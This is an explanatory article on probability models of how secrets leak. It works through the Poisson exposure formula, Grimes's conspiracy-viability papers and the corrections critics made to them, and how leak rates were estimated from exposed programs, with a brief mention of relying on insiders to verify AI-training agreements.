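# Mathematical models of how secrets leak, and how their leak rates are estimated

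## The question and the basic mathematics of leaking

Mathematical models of leaking estimate how likely a secret is to come out if N people share it for t years. The usual approach assumes that each person who knows the secret has a small chance per year of revealing it, called the leak rate, p, and uses this to calculate the chance for the whole group. For a real secret, N, t and p are all uncertain. The leak rate is usually the hardest to estimate, because nobody can observe it directly.

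People who test conspiracy theories ask the question about the past. For example, the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings implies that a great many employees have kept quiet since 1969. If a group of that size would almost certainly have let the secret out by now, the lack of any credible leak counts against the claim. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built the best-known model of this kind to examine four claims about the Moon landings, climate change, vaccination and a suppressed cure for cancer. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, extended the approach to claims about the pandemic.

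People who plan how to check an international agreement on AI ask the same question about the future. Suppose that states agree to limit the training of advanced AI models, and one of them secretly carries out a training run over some months. The others want to know whether they can count on an insider to reveal it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe three ways of relying on insiders: whistleblower programs, interviews of staff, and national intelligence work. All three make use of the fact that large groups find it hard to collude without somebody talking. Baker, Kulp and colleagues regard whistleblower programs as simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness, because the result depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, which are in effect N and p. The AI Futures Project, which has published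 a detailed plan for such an agreement, reports in *additional research for plan a* (2026) that its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain about them.

The reliance on insiders comes from nuclear arms control. *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a chapter of a 2005 report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, estimates that a fully clandestine weapons program would have a staff of several hundred or more. It argues that a leak or defection by one of them could be enough to expose the program and set off inspections. The chapter relies on N being large and does not estimate p.

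Here, a leak is an insider's disclosure, deliberate or accidental, whether or not anyone believes it. Exposure is the point at which the relevant audience (the public, a government or a treaty body) accepts that the secret program exists. Insiders are the people the modeller counts as able to reveal the secret, and their number, N, means little unless the modeller specifies who they are. Discovery from outside, such as through a satellite photograph, is not a leak, and the simplest model leaves it out. Grimes also limited his model to exposure from within.

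### From one person to a group

If an insider has probability p of leaking a secret in any given year, the chance that they stay silent that year is 1 − p. For example, if p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of silence is 0.9999. If each year is independent of the others, the chance of two silent years is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of t silent years is (1 − p)^t.

Now add a second insider with the same leak rate, who decides independently of the first. The secret survives only if both keep silent, so their chances multiply, and every further insider brings in another factor of (1 − p)^t. For N people over t years the chance that nobody leaks is

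(1 − p)^(Nt).

It is as if somebody tossed a very lopsided coin Nt times and the secret survived only if the coin never once landed on its rare side. The exposure probability, L, is the chance that the secret has come out by time t. If any leak exposes the secret, L is whatever remains:

L = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt).

Most writers use a smoother version. Any power can be written with the number e (about 2.718) and the natural logarithm, so (1 − p)^(Nt) equals e^(Nt × ln(1 − p)). The logarithm has the expansion ln(1 − p) = −p − p²/2 − p³/3 and so on. When p is small, the terms after the first hardly count, and ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. This gives the standard formula:

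L = 1 − e^(−pNt).

The shortcut makes the exponent too small by a fraction of about p/2, which is one part in 20,000 when p is 1 in 10,000. Even if each member has a 1 in 10 chance of talking every year, the error is only about 5%. The smooth version also works for parts of a year, so it can be used for a secret that has to last only eight months.

If 1,000 people share a secret for two years, with a leak rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, then pNt = 0.0001 × 1,000 × 2 = 0.2. The chance that nobody leaks is e^(−0.2), or about 0.819, so L is about 18%. The exact formula, which uses powers, gives the same figure to within a thousandth of a percentage point. The leak rate is invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

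### Person-years

The product Nt is the number of person-years, where one person-year is one person keeping the secret for one year. The example contains 2,000 person-years. Epidemiologists count exposure to a risk in the same way. The expected number of leaks is the leak rate times the number of person-years, or 0.2 in the example.

Person-years also work for a group that changes in size. If 1,000 people know the secret in the first year and 400 in the second, the total is 1,400 person-years, which replaces Nt in the formula. Each person counts for as long as they know the secret, which may be much longer than they held the job. South Africa's secret nuclear weapons program, for example, reportedly employed 1,000 people in all but never more than 300 at once, according to the National Academies. Counting only current staff would give far fewer person-years than also counting former staff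 who still remember what they did.

### Hazard and the Poisson process

The hazard is the rate at which exposure occurs at a given moment, provided it has not occurred yet. In the simplest model it is p times N, or 0.1 per year for the 1,000 people in the example. A secret that is still intact at the start of a month therefore has a little over a 0.8% chance of being exposed during that month.

A hazard is a rate, not a probability. A small yearly hazard nearly equals the probability of a leak within the year, but a hazard can exceed 1. With 20,000 insiders and the same leak rate, the hazard is 2 per year. Leaks would then come every six months on average, and the chance of at least one within a year would be 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%.

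The formula is based on the Poisson process, a model of events that happen independently of one another at a given average rate. Grimes gives cars arriving at a traffic light and radiation damage to DNA as standard uses of the same statistics. If the average number of events in some period is m, the chance of exactly k events is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (and 0! is 1). In the example m is 0.2, so the chance of no leak is 81.9%, of exactly one leak 16.4%, of two 1.6%, and of three or more about 0.1%. The formula for L combines all the cases with at least one leak, since a secret can come out only once.

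The insiders need not be equally likely to talk. If each person leaks as an independent Poisson process, the group's rate is the sum of the individual rates. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 people would never talk and that each of the other ten has a 1 in 100 chance of talking per year. The sum is still 0.1 per year, and L after two years is still about 18%. So p is best read as an average over the people the modeller has counted, and a low average can include a few people who are much more likely to talk.

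### No memory

If the hazard is constant, the chance of a leak in the next few years doesn't depend on how long the secret has already been kept. Suppose that the 1,000 insiders have kept their secret for ten years. The chance that it comes out in the next two years is 18%, exactly what it was at the start. Statisticians call this property memorylessness, and many people find it odd. The chance that the secret survives s + t years, given that it has survived s years, is e^(−pN(s + t)) / e^(−pNs) = e^(−pNt), which doesn't depend on s.

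If a secret has not leaked already, its age therefore does not change its risk of leaking in the coming year. L still climbs towards 1, because the same risk recurs every year. But somebody who knows p and N cannot predict any better how much longer the secret will hold after learning that it has held for a decade.

### What the formula implies

Since N and t appear only as a product, doubling either has the same effect. With 2,000 people for two years, or 1,000 people for four, pNt is 0.4 and L is 33%. This is less than twice 18% because part of the added risk falls on cases in which the secret was already out. Doubling the person-years squares the chance that the secret survives (0.819 × 0.819 is about 0.670). When pNt is small, it approximates L well. For example, when pNt is 0.02, L is 2.0%.

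The median time to exposure is the time by which the secret has an even chance of having come out. Setting L to 1/2 gives e^(−pNt) = 1/2, so the median is t = ln 2/(pN), or about 0.693/(pN). For the 1,000 people, it is 6.9 years. The mean is longer, 1/(pN) or ten years, because a few groups keep the secret for a very long time. The table gives L for groups of different sizes, all with a leak rate of 1 in 10,000 per person per year.

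| Insiders (N) | L after 6 months | L after 2 years | L after 10 years | Median time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 69 years |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 18% | 63% | 6.9 years |
| 10,000 | 39% | 86% | over 99.9% | 8 months |

A tenfold error in the leak rate changes the result as much as a tenfold error in the headcount. For the group of 1,000 people, the chance of exposure within two years would be 86% (as in the bottom row) if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, but 2% (as in the top row) if it were 1 in 100,000. A modeller who knows p only to within a factor of ten either way can therefore say very little about this group.

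The date of exposure is hard to predict even when p and N are known exactly. The group of 1,000 has a 5% chance of losing its secret within about six months and a 5% chance of still keeping it after 30 years. The second period is about 58 times as long as the first, whatever the values of p and N.

Solving the formula for N gives the number of people at which the risk of a leak reaches a chosen level L: N = −ln(1 − L)/(pt). Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the secret per year. Over two years, a plotter who will accept no more than a 5% risk of exposure can let in about 256 people, while an inspector who wants to be 95% sure that a leak will occur needs about 15,000 people to know the secret. If the number is between these two, neither can be as confident as they want to be.

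Much of the policy debate about insiders concerns how to change one of these numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would void contracts that restrict protected disclosures and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes reporting channels that withstand intense state surveillance. Both proposals are meant to raise p. A state that wanted to cheat could lower p by screening its staff. It could also lower N, as the National Academies point out, by dividing up knowledge so that fewer workers understand what they are building, or shorten t by finishing sooner. In the formula, halving any one of p, N and t has the same effect.

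### The assumptions

The formula L = 1 − e^(−pNt) rests on four assumptions:

- The leak rate stays constant for as long as the secret lasts.
- Insiders leak independently, so that one person's silence or disclosure does not affect anyone else's.
- The modeller knows N, the number of people able to reveal the secret.
- One leak is enough to expose the secret.

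## The 2016 model of conspiracy viability

Grimes made all four of these assumptions in his paper, published in PLOS ONE in January 2016. He was a physicist doing cancer research at Oxford who also wrote about science for newspapers, and believers in scientific conspiracies often wrote to him. Their messages prompted the study, according to Oxford University's press release about it, *Too many minions spoil the plot*.

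He supposed that each claim was true and worked out how long the people involved could have kept quiet. He did not want to dismiss such beliefs out of hand, because some conspiracies, such as Watergate, turn out to be real. He hoped the calculation would show how large a plot each claim requires and whether a plot of that size could last. He also hoped to persuade undecided people who had doubts about vaccines or climate science.

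His definition comes from the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule. They describe a conspiracy theory as an explanation of some event or practice "by reference to the machinations of powerful people", who try to conceal their role at least until they have achieved their aims. A conspiracy theory in this sense can be true or false. The definition matters little to the mathematics, where a conspiracy is just a group of people with something to hide, so the same equations would apply to a surprise party or a weapons program.

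The model leaves out journalists, rival scientists and foreign spies. Grimes argued that such outsiders could only make exposure more likely, so omitting them makes conspiracies look more viable.

### The published equations

The paper gives the exposure probability as

L = 1 − e^(−tφ),

where φ (the Greek letter phi) is the average number of leaks expected per year. For φ, Grimes used

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

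φ is the chance that at least one of the N insiders talks within a year. For 1,000 people with a leak rate p of 1 in 10,000, φ is 0.095, close to the hazard pN of 0.1. After two years the probability of a leak, L, is 17%, against 18% from the standard formula. The two versions differ much only for very large groups, because φ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, while pN can.

N may change over time, and the paper offers three forms for it. If a deception needs constant upkeep, anybody who leaves has to be replaced, so N stays at its starting value, N₀. A climate fraud would be an example, since somebody would have to keep faking the data.

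Other secrets concern a single event, after which nobody new has to know. The group then shrinks as its members die. Grimes described this with the Gompertz curve, a standard model of human mortality:

N(t) = N₀ × e^((α/β) × (1 − e^(β(t + a)))),

where a is the average age of the insiders at the time of the event, α is 0.0001 and β is 0.085. With these constants the yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years of age, from 0.3% at 40 to 9% at 80. Of a group of 40-year-olds, a little over a third would still be alive 40 years later.

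The third form describes conspirators who get rid of one another. If the group halves in every period of length h, then N(t) = N₀ × e^(−λt), where λ = ln 2/h. Grimes doubted that this ever happens, because murdering the other conspirators would be a new conspiracy with its own risk of exposure, and the survivors would probably panic. He suggested that p might then grow in proportion to the rate at which people vanish, as p₀ × e^(λt). In that case p rises exactly as fast as N falls, so their product stays constant and the murders don't help the conspirators.

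In the original paper, L eventually fell in both cases where the group shrinks, which would mean that an exposed secret could become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016), published that March, replaced the product tφ with an integral that adds up the hazard over time. The main results did not change, because they assume a group of constant size.

### Results for four conspiracy theories

Grimes set the leak rate at about four in a million (4.09 × 10⁻⁶) per person per year, the lowest of three values he had estimated from real programs that were exposed. At this rate, a person keeping a secret alone would keep it for an average of about 240,000 years. He meant the low rate to favor the conspirators, because a plot that would be exposed even with members this discreet would be exposed sooner with ordinary people.

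He then counted the people who would have to be involved in each conspiracy. For the Moon landings he used NASA's peak employment, in 1965. For climate change he counted published climate scientists, NASA staff and the members of four scientific societies, and he considered only the claim that the climate is not changing at all. For vaccination he counted the staff of the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) and the World Health Organization (WHO), both with and without drug company employees. For the suppressed cancer cure he counted all employees of eight large drug companies. The table shows how long each group would take to reach a 95% chance of exposure, which he called imminent failure.

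| Claim | People counted | Insiders (N) | Time until L reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked Moon landings | NASA workforce | 411,000 | 3.68 years |
| Climate fraud, narrow | Published climate scientists | 29,083 | 26.77 years |
| Climate fraud, broad | Scientists and scientific bodies | 405,000 | 3.70 years |
| Vaccine cover-up, narrow | CDC and WHO staff | 22,000 | 34.78 years |
| Vaccine cover-up, broad | CDC, WHO and drug company staff | 736,000 | 3.15 years |
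| Suppressed cancer cure | Drug company staff | 714,000 | 3.17 years |

If the Moon landings had been a hoax with 411,000 insiders, φ would be 0.814. L reaches 95% when e^(−tφ) falls to 0.05, which happens when tφ is about 3.00, so t is 3.00/0.814, or 3.68 years. Treating the hoax as a single event gives the same answer, because hardly any insiders would die in so short a time.

The four largest groups all last between three and four years, although the biggest of them has nearly twice as many people as the smallest. The times are similar because φ has a ceiling, so even a conspiracy of the whole human race would need three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

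The 95% mark is also a poor guide to when a secret would come out. A vaccine cover-up by 22,000 people would have an even chance of exposure after about eight years, long before the 35 years in the table. A Moon landing hoax would have an even chance of exposure after about ten months.

The model predicts that broad versions of a conspiracy claim, which involve many people, would be exposed within a few years. Narrow versions could last for decades, so the lack of a leak so far is much weaker evidence against them. Grimes defended testing the broad versions by arguing that if a small group faked climate data, other researchers would notice when they used the data, just as they catch ordinary scientific fraud. To prevent this, the plotters would have to bring in most of the field. The equations cannot settle how many people would have to know, and critics have disputed his headcounts.

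### How large a secret group can be

Grimes also calculated how many people can share a secret while keeping the chance of exposure at or below 5%, again using the lowest leak rate.

| Time the secret must last | Largest group with L at or below 5% |
|---|---|
| 5 years | about 2,520 |
| 10 years | 1,257 |
| 20 years | 628 |
| 50 years | 251 |
| 100 years | 125 |

Grimes first put the limit for a single event at about 650 people, and his correction raised it to about 1,328 over ten years. The corrected limit is only slightly higher than the 1,257 for a group of constant size, because few people in their forties die within a decade.

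A low leak rate is a cautious assumption for someone arguing that a plot would have come out, but a reckless one for a plotter, because it raises the estimate of how many people can keep the secret. At the highest of the three estimated rates, 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, the limit for five years would be 42 people instead of about 2,520.

Grimes concluded that conspiracies that stay secret probably do so because they are small, not because their members are unusually discreet. In his model, a smaller N and a smaller p protect a plot equally well. His conclusion therefore depends on his judgment that people's discretion varies less than the size of plots, and he had only three cases to base it on.

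### The COVID-19 paper

Five years later, Grimes applied the model to three claims about the pandemic: that COVID-19 was a hoax or was engineered, that it was a pretext for mass vaccination, and that 5G mobile phone signals caused it. He cited one survey in which a quarter of Americans thought the pandemic was definitely or probably planned, and another in which 12% of Australians blamed 5G.

The new paper works in weeks. Its leak rate of 7.69 × 10⁻⁸ per person per week is the old rate, rounded to four in a million per year and divided by 52. It also uses the corrected form of the equation, because this time the number of insiders grows. As the pandemic went on, more and more scientists studied the virus, and each of them would have had to join the cover-up. Grimes estimated their number from LitCovid, a database of research papers on COVID-19, by assuming three new authors per paper. After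 t weeks the total number of insiders is

N(t) = N₀ + 383 × t^1.714,

where N₀ is the fixed staff of whichever organisations are in on the plot. The second term comes to about 20,000 researchers after ten weeks and 335,000 after a year. For N₀ he counted 52,765 people at public health bodies, 886,640 at drug companies and about 2.1 million at telecoms companies. The "grand conspiracy" in the last row of his main table includes all of them and the researchers as well.

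| Insiders | Weeks until L reaches 50% | Weeks until L reaches 75% | Weeks until L reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health bodies | 171 | 342 | 740 |
| Public health bodies and researchers | 50 | 71 | 97 |
| Drug companies | 11 | 21 | 45 |
| Drug companies and public health bodies | 10 | 20 | 43 |
| Drug companies, public health bodies and researchers | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Telecoms companies | 5 | 10 | 20 |
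| Grand conspiracy | 4 | 7 | 14 |

A plot among drug company staff reaches a 95% chance of exposure in 45 weeks here, compared with more than three years in the 2016 paper. The headcount is only about a quarter larger, so most of the difference comes from the switch from years to weeks, which raises the maximum φ from 1 per year to 1 per week.

The paper appeared in March 2021, about a year into the pandemic. By then, a secret confined to the public health bodies would have had only a 19% chance of leaking, so the lack of a leak was weak evidence against such a secret. The case against a hoax depends on including the researchers, which shortens the time to a 50% chance of exposure from more than three years to less than one.

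Grimes expected believers to reply that only a few people in each organisation would know the truth, but he argued that this could not work in medicine because scientists check one another's claims. He gave a similar answer to the idea that a handful of people had built the virus as a weapon. Its genome had been public since January 2020, so any later researcher who found signs of tampering would have had to help hide them. He thought the claim that the virus was man-made yet impossible to tell from a natural one bordered on untestable.

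He also varied the leak rate across a hundredfold range and the number of insiders from 25,000 to a million. Only conspiracies with both a low leak rate and few insiders lasted long.

### The caveats

Grimes called his headcounts order-of-magnitude estimates at best and accepted that better data would change p. He acknowledged that a leak rate drawn only from exposed conspiracies might be too high, though he thought his other choices more than offset this. He expected the rate to vary between conspiracies with how much the members had at stake, but never to reach zero, because even a devoted conspirator can send a document to the wrong person.

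The model also leaves out what insiders think and how they affect one another. Grimes suggested that later researchers build agent-based models, which are computer simulations that follow each person separately. Each insider would have their own character, perhaps drawn from psychological data, and rules for dealing with the others. The simulation could include friction inside the group, or a resignation that encourages a colleague to talk. It would need far more information than three numbers, and such information is scarce for secret groups.

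He thought a calculation like his could help only people who were still open to persuasion. He cited a study of Californian parents in which clear explanations corrected mistaken beliefs about vaccines and autism, but made parents who firmly opposed vaccination more entrenched.

### How the press received it

Most newspapers that covered the paper took their figures from Oxford University's press release. The release listed both headcounts for the vaccine cover-up but gave a time to exposure only for the larger one, three years and two months. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can mathematics help solve conspiracy theory debates?* put the cover-up at 22,000 people and reported that all four plots would be exposed within three to four years. The paper estimates that 22,000 people would keep the secret for almost 35 years. The Daily Herald's *The Internet's favorite conspiracies would involve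 too many people to stay secret*, however, explained that the answer depends on whether the drug companies are part of the plot.

Mother Jones' *This Chart Shows Why Your Conspiracy Theory Is Really Dumb* (2016) calculated that if the climate fraud had begun with the climatologist James Hansen's testimony to Congress in 1988, it would have come out by 1992 under the broad version and by 2015 under the narrow one. On 2 February, a week after the paper appeared, the magazine added a note from Chris Bauch, an editor at PLOS ONE, who said that Grimes "should have used a different model for some of the analyses" but expected the conclusions to stand.

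Robbins (2017) was much harsher in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*. He blamed the journal's reviewers for missing an elementary calculus mistake, and complained that sceptics had shared headlines as bogus as the pseudoscience they oppose. He agreed that large groups cannot hide things for long, but thought everybody already knew this.

The pandemic brought the 2016 paper new readers. A writer at The Correspondent learned of it from an episode of John Oliver's television program *Last Week Tonight* about coronavirus conspiracy theories, and found the reasoning interesting even though the sample was skewed.

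Some people have also used the model to support religious belief. Robbins describes a talk on BBC Radio 4 in which Anne Atkins cited the paper as evidence for the resurrection of Jesus, arguing that so many witnesses could not have kept up a lie. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Scientist Uses Moon Landing Conspiracy Math* (2026) reported on a study by Nathan Rockwood that makes a similar case, and noted that such predictions cannot establish whether the miracle occurred. At most, the model can count against a deliberate deception by many people, since witnesses who were sincerely mistaken would have had no secret to leak.

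## Errors in the equations and what survives them

Three days after the paper appeared, Jonathan Jones, writing as nmrqip (2016), posted the comment *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* on the journal's website. He pointed out the mistake that makes the exposure probability L eventually fall when a group shrinks, and compared the falling curves to dead patients coming back to life. He credited Adam Jacobs, of the website statsguy.co.uk, with spotting the mistake.

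Grimes corrected this mistake in March 2016, but he did not correct another that limits how soon even an enormous group can lose its secret in his model.

### Adding up a changing hazard

The formula L = 1 − e^(−pNt) works only if the hazard stays the same. If the hazard changes, the modeller has to add it up over time. Divide the period into short steps of length Δ. If the hazard during one step is h, the chance of getting through that step without a leak is very nearly e^(−hΔ). The secret survives only if it gets through every step, so these chances multiply and their exponents add. As the steps become shorter, the sum turns into an integral:

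L(t) = 1 − e^(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds.

Statisticians call H the cumulative hazard. The formula is standard in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a death or a machine failure. *Statistical approaches to identifying significant differences in predictive performance*, a paper comparing methods for predicting survival, includes it in its basic definitions. For a group with a single leak rate, h is p times N, and H is p times the person-years so far.

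Suppose a group's hazard is 0.1 per year for five years and then 0.3 per year for another five, because its members care less about the secret. After ten years, H is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 and L is 86%. Using the final hazard of 0.3 in the formula for a constant hazard would give an H of 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 and an L of 95%.

Grimes made this kind of substitution when he took the formula for a constant φ, his yearly rate of leaks, and replaced φ with its value at time t. The resulting formula treats the group as if it had always been as small as it is at time t. Robbins confirmed this with a simple computer simulation. Ten years into a plot that began with 5,000 people and has shrunk to 2,500, the published formula gives the answer for a plot that had 2,500 members all along.

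The paper's own example has 5,000 insiders, a leak rate of 5 in a million per year, and a group that halves every ten years. The table compares the published formula with the corrected one.

| Years since the start | Insiders left | L, published formula | L, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,500 | 11.7% | 16.4% |
| 20 | 1,250 | 11.7% | 23.5% |
| 30 | 625 | 8.9% | 26.9% |
| 50 | 156 | 3.8% | 29.3% |
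| 100 | 5 | 0.2% | 30.1% |

The published curve peaks at 12% after 14 years and then falls towards zero. After 50 years it counts only 156 × 50, or about 7,800, person-years, although the group has accumulated about 70,000. The fall from 11.7% to 3.8% between years 20 and 50 would also mean a minus 8% chance of exposure during those 30 years. Jones thought any competent reviewer should have noticed the negative probabilities, since the paper displayed the falling curves and discussed what they meant.

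The corrected curve levels off because a group that keeps halving accumulates at most about 72,000 person-years. Multiplying that by the leak rate gives 0.36 expected leaks, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − e^(−0.36), or about 30%. For a group of 5,000 people who start at an average age of 40 and die of old age, the published curve peaks at 38% after 29 years, while the corrected curve levels off at about 56%.

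So a secret kept by a shrinking group may never come out. In the halving example, about seven secrets in ten would outlast everyone who knew them. The chance that such a secret will ever leak also depends on its age, which it would not do under a constant hazard. It falls from 30% at the start to only about 9% if the secret has survived for 20 years.

Robbins doubted that the hazard falls in proportion to the number of living insiders. He pointed out that papers left in attics can reveal a secret after their owners die, and that some secrets become less important to protect over time. The integral can include both effects if the modeller knows how large they are.

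### The reply and the correction

Grimes answered Jones within an hour and a half. He called the comment an "excellent and helpful observation" and said he would look into it after his annual leave. Two days later Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, agreed that the shrinking groups should be modelled with a Poisson process with a changing rate. He expected the conclusions to stand, because the mistake had made exposure look less likely than it was.

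In his correction, Grimes redrew two graphs to match the integral and told readers to disregard an equation for when L peaks, since none of the corrected curves has a peak.

For a single event, the corrected formula lowers the limit over the group's whole lifetime from about 650 people to about 380. The corrected figure of about 1,328 can be misread as an increase, but it covers only the first ten years.

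Bauch later wrote in the nmrqip thread that the flaw "necessarily renders the analysis conservative". This is true of groups that shrink. If a group grows, the same mistake treats it as if it had always been its final size, which overstates the chance of exposure. In the COVID-19 paper, where the group grows, Grimes used the integral and found that public health bodies and researchers together would reach a 95% chance of exposure after 97 weeks. His original formula would have given about 68 weeks.

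The conclusions survived the correction, but this did not reassure Robbins. He argued that if removing a major error from a model makes no difference to the results, nobody tested that part of the model properly. The paper predicted that all the conspiracies it covered would fail too soon for deaths to matter much. He compared this to Newton proposing that everything falls to the ground within two seconds, after testing the idea only from heights of up to a metre.

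### The three-year minimum

The rate of a Poisson process of leaks is the average number of leaks per year, which is p times N. Grimes described φ as this average but calculated it as 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is the chance of at least one leak in a year. A year with five leaks then counts the same as a year with one, so φ cannot exceed 1.

With φ at its maximum of 1 per year, L is 1 − e^(−t). It reaches 50% after ln 2 years, or about eight months, and 95% after −ln 0.05 years, or 3.0 years. These are the shortest possible times for a group of any size.

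The mistake also makes the model inconsistent. For a Moon landing hoax with 411,000 insiders and the paper's lowest leak rate, φ is 0.814, so the chance of a leak within the first year should be 81%. Putting the same φ into L = 1 − e^(−tφ) with t = 1 gives 56%.

The remedy is to convert the yearly probability into a rate. Jones, Epstein and García-Mochón (2017), in *A Procedure for Deriving Formulas to Convert Transition Rates to Probabilities*, discuss the usual conversion in health economics, in which a rate r over a time t gives a probability of 1 − e^(−rt). They warn that it fails when several different events can happen, but here the only event is a leak. Inverting the formula, a yearly probability φ corresponds to a rate of −ln(1 − φ). Since 1 − φ is (1 − p)^N, the rate is −N × ln(1 − p), which is very nearly pN, the hazard in the standard formula.

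For the Moon landing hoax, pN is 1.68 per year, so L reaches 95% after 3.00/1.68 = 1.8 years, instead of the published 3.68. The last column of the next table gives the results of the same calculation for all the conspiracies in the 2016 paper, with the leak rate unchanged.

| Claim | Expected leaks per year (pN) | Published time until L reaches 95% | Time from the standard formula |
|---|---|---|---|
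| Faked Moon landings | 1.68 | 3.68 years | 1.8 years |
| Climate fraud, narrow | 0.12 | 26.77 years | 25.2 years |
| Climate fraud, broad | 1.66 | 3.70 years | 1.8 years |
| Vaccine cover-up, narrow | 0.09 | 34.78 years | 33.3 years |
| Vaccine cover-up, broad | 3.01 | 3.15 years | 1.0 years |
| Suppressed cancer cure | 2.92 | 3.17 years | 1.0 years |

The standard formula makes the times inversely proportional to the headcounts, as they should be, instead of clustering them just above three years for the four large groups.

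### Years, weeks and days

With φ, the maximum leak rate is one per unit of time, whatever the unit, so a secret's predicted lifetime wrongly depends on whether the modeller counts in weeks or years. The 2016 paper counts in years and the 2021 paper in weeks, so the minimum time to a 95% chance of exposure is three years in the first and three weeks in the second.

Grimes did not compare the two versions. The next table compares them for the 886,640 drug company staff in the 2021 paper, using the same leak rate of about four in a million per year and changing only the unit of time.

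| Unit of time used for φ | Time until L reaches 95% |
|---|---|
| Decade | about 30 years |
| Year | 160 weeks |
| Month | 51 weeks |
| Week (as in the 2021 paper) | 45 weeks |
| Day | 44 weeks |
| Standard formula, any unit | 44 weeks |

As the unit gets smaller, the chance of two leaks within one unit becomes negligible, and the result approaches the standard formula's. Switching to weeks therefore removed nearly all the error for the drug companies. For the "grand conspiracy" of about three million people and the researchers, the 2021 paper gives 14 weeks. The standard formula gives about 13 weeks, and the yearly version would give 156.

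Kloptdatwel, a Dutch sceptical website, pointed out the underlying mistake in 2016, in a footnote added to its article on the paper within a week of publication. It explained that for a constant group the exponent should contain N times the individual leak rate, and that the correct formula would predict much earlier leaks for plots with hundreds of thousands of members. A commenter on the article noted that Grimes's formula implies a minimum time to exposure however large N is, but put the minimum for a 50% chance at around four months, when the formula gives about eight. After the official correction came out in March, another commenter complained that it was still wrong because it kept φ. The 2021 paper also kept φ and called it a hazard function.

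### How much the errors matter

The error from using φ depends on pN, the expected number of leaks per year. When pN is small, φ is too low by a fraction of about pN/2. For 1,000 people at the lowest leak rate, pN is 0.004 and the error is 0.2%. Grimes's limits on the size of a secret group therefore hardly change. The standard formula lowers the largest group that can keep a secret for five years by 13, from about 2,520 people. At his highest leak rate, however, pN for the same 1,000 people is about 0.25, and the published formula makes the time to exposure about 13% too long.

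The formula is badly wrong for large groups that keep a secret for a short time. For a project lasting eight months, with time measured in years, it cannot give an exposure probability above 49%, however many insiders there are or how talkative they are. For a secret that has to last only months, pN is the better leak rate to use in the model.

Grimes also used φ to estimate the leak rate, where it has a small effect in the opposite direction. With the standard formula, his lowest rate would have been 3.85 instead of 4.09 in a million, about 6% lower. At that rate, a Moon landing hoax would take 1.9 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure, still about half the published time.

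His argument against large conspiracies is stronger after both corrections. If his headcounts and leak rate are right, the broad versions of the four plots would have been exposed even sooner than he calculated. The narrow versions could still last for decades.

### Whether anything original remains

Robbins argued in the nmrqip thread that the shrinking groups were the paper's only substantial original idea. He saw the rest as a standard probability curve using a leak rate he considered unsupportable, partly because it came from just three cases.

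The economist Richard Tol argued that not even the shrinking groups were original. He pointed out that the statistician David Cox had published survival models with changing probabilities in 1972, in a paper cited more than 40,000 times. Tol also noted that Grimes had cited a statistics textbook to justify a parameter but not the method. Jones added that the simpler case, with a constant rate, went back to Poisson in the 1830s.

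Bauch replied that a paper can apply old mathematics to a new subject, and that he knew of nobody who had used a Poisson process to examine belief in conspiracies. He wrote that hardly any science would get done if all new science needed new mathematics. He compared expecting a citation for the Poisson process to expecting one to Leibniz for every integral.

The model's formula comes from a textbook, which helps anyone who wants to use it, because statisticians have long known how the formula behaves and how to adapt it to a changing hazard. The paper's faults came from departing from that formula. Bauch's defence justifies publishing the idea, but the value of a new application depends on the numbers put into it. Tol ended the exchange by accepting that citing Poisson and Cox was polite but not necessary, and concluding that the paper's contribution had to be empirical. That contribution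 therefore depends on the estimate of p.

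## Fitting the leak rate to three exposed programs

Grimes estimated p from secrets that had come out. He chose three American programs for which he could find a headcount and a duration: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee syphilis study and an FBI forensic science scandal.

Calculating p requires the number of people involved, the duration, and L, the probability that the secret would have been exposed by then. Nobody knows what L was on the day of exposure. Some secrets come out when L is only 10%, and others last until it is 90%. Grimes assumed that L had reached at least one half.

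### Solving for p

If L is exactly one half, then e^(−tφ) is also one half, so tφ = ln 2 and φ = ln 2/t. Since φ is 1 − (1 − p)^N in his model, the leak rate is

p = 1 − (1 − ln 2/t)^(1/N).

For PRISM, he counted 30,000 insiders and six years of secrecy. φ is therefore 0.693/6, or 0.1155 per year, so the chance that all 30,000 people stay silent for a year is 0.8845. The chance that one person stays silent for a year is the 30,000th root of 0.8845, or 0.99999591, so p, the chance that one person leaks in a year, is 0.00000409.

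The standard formula gives a simpler equation, p = ln 2/(Nt), and slightly lower rates. The table shows the rates from both equations, in leaks per million person-years.

| Program | Insiders (N) | Years (t) | Person-years | Published leak rate | Rate from the standard formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 180,000 | 4.09 | 3.85 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 167,500 | 4.20 | 4.14 |
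| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 3,000 | 245 | 231 |

The standard formula works for any duration, but the published equation has no solution for a secret that came out within about eight months, because ln 2/t is then greater than 1. The published equation therefore excludes the fastest exposures, which would tend to raise the estimate.

The rates for PRISM and Tuskegee are nearly equal, while the FBI rate is 60 times as high. All three depend on headcounts and dates that Grimes admitted were uncertain.

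### PRISM

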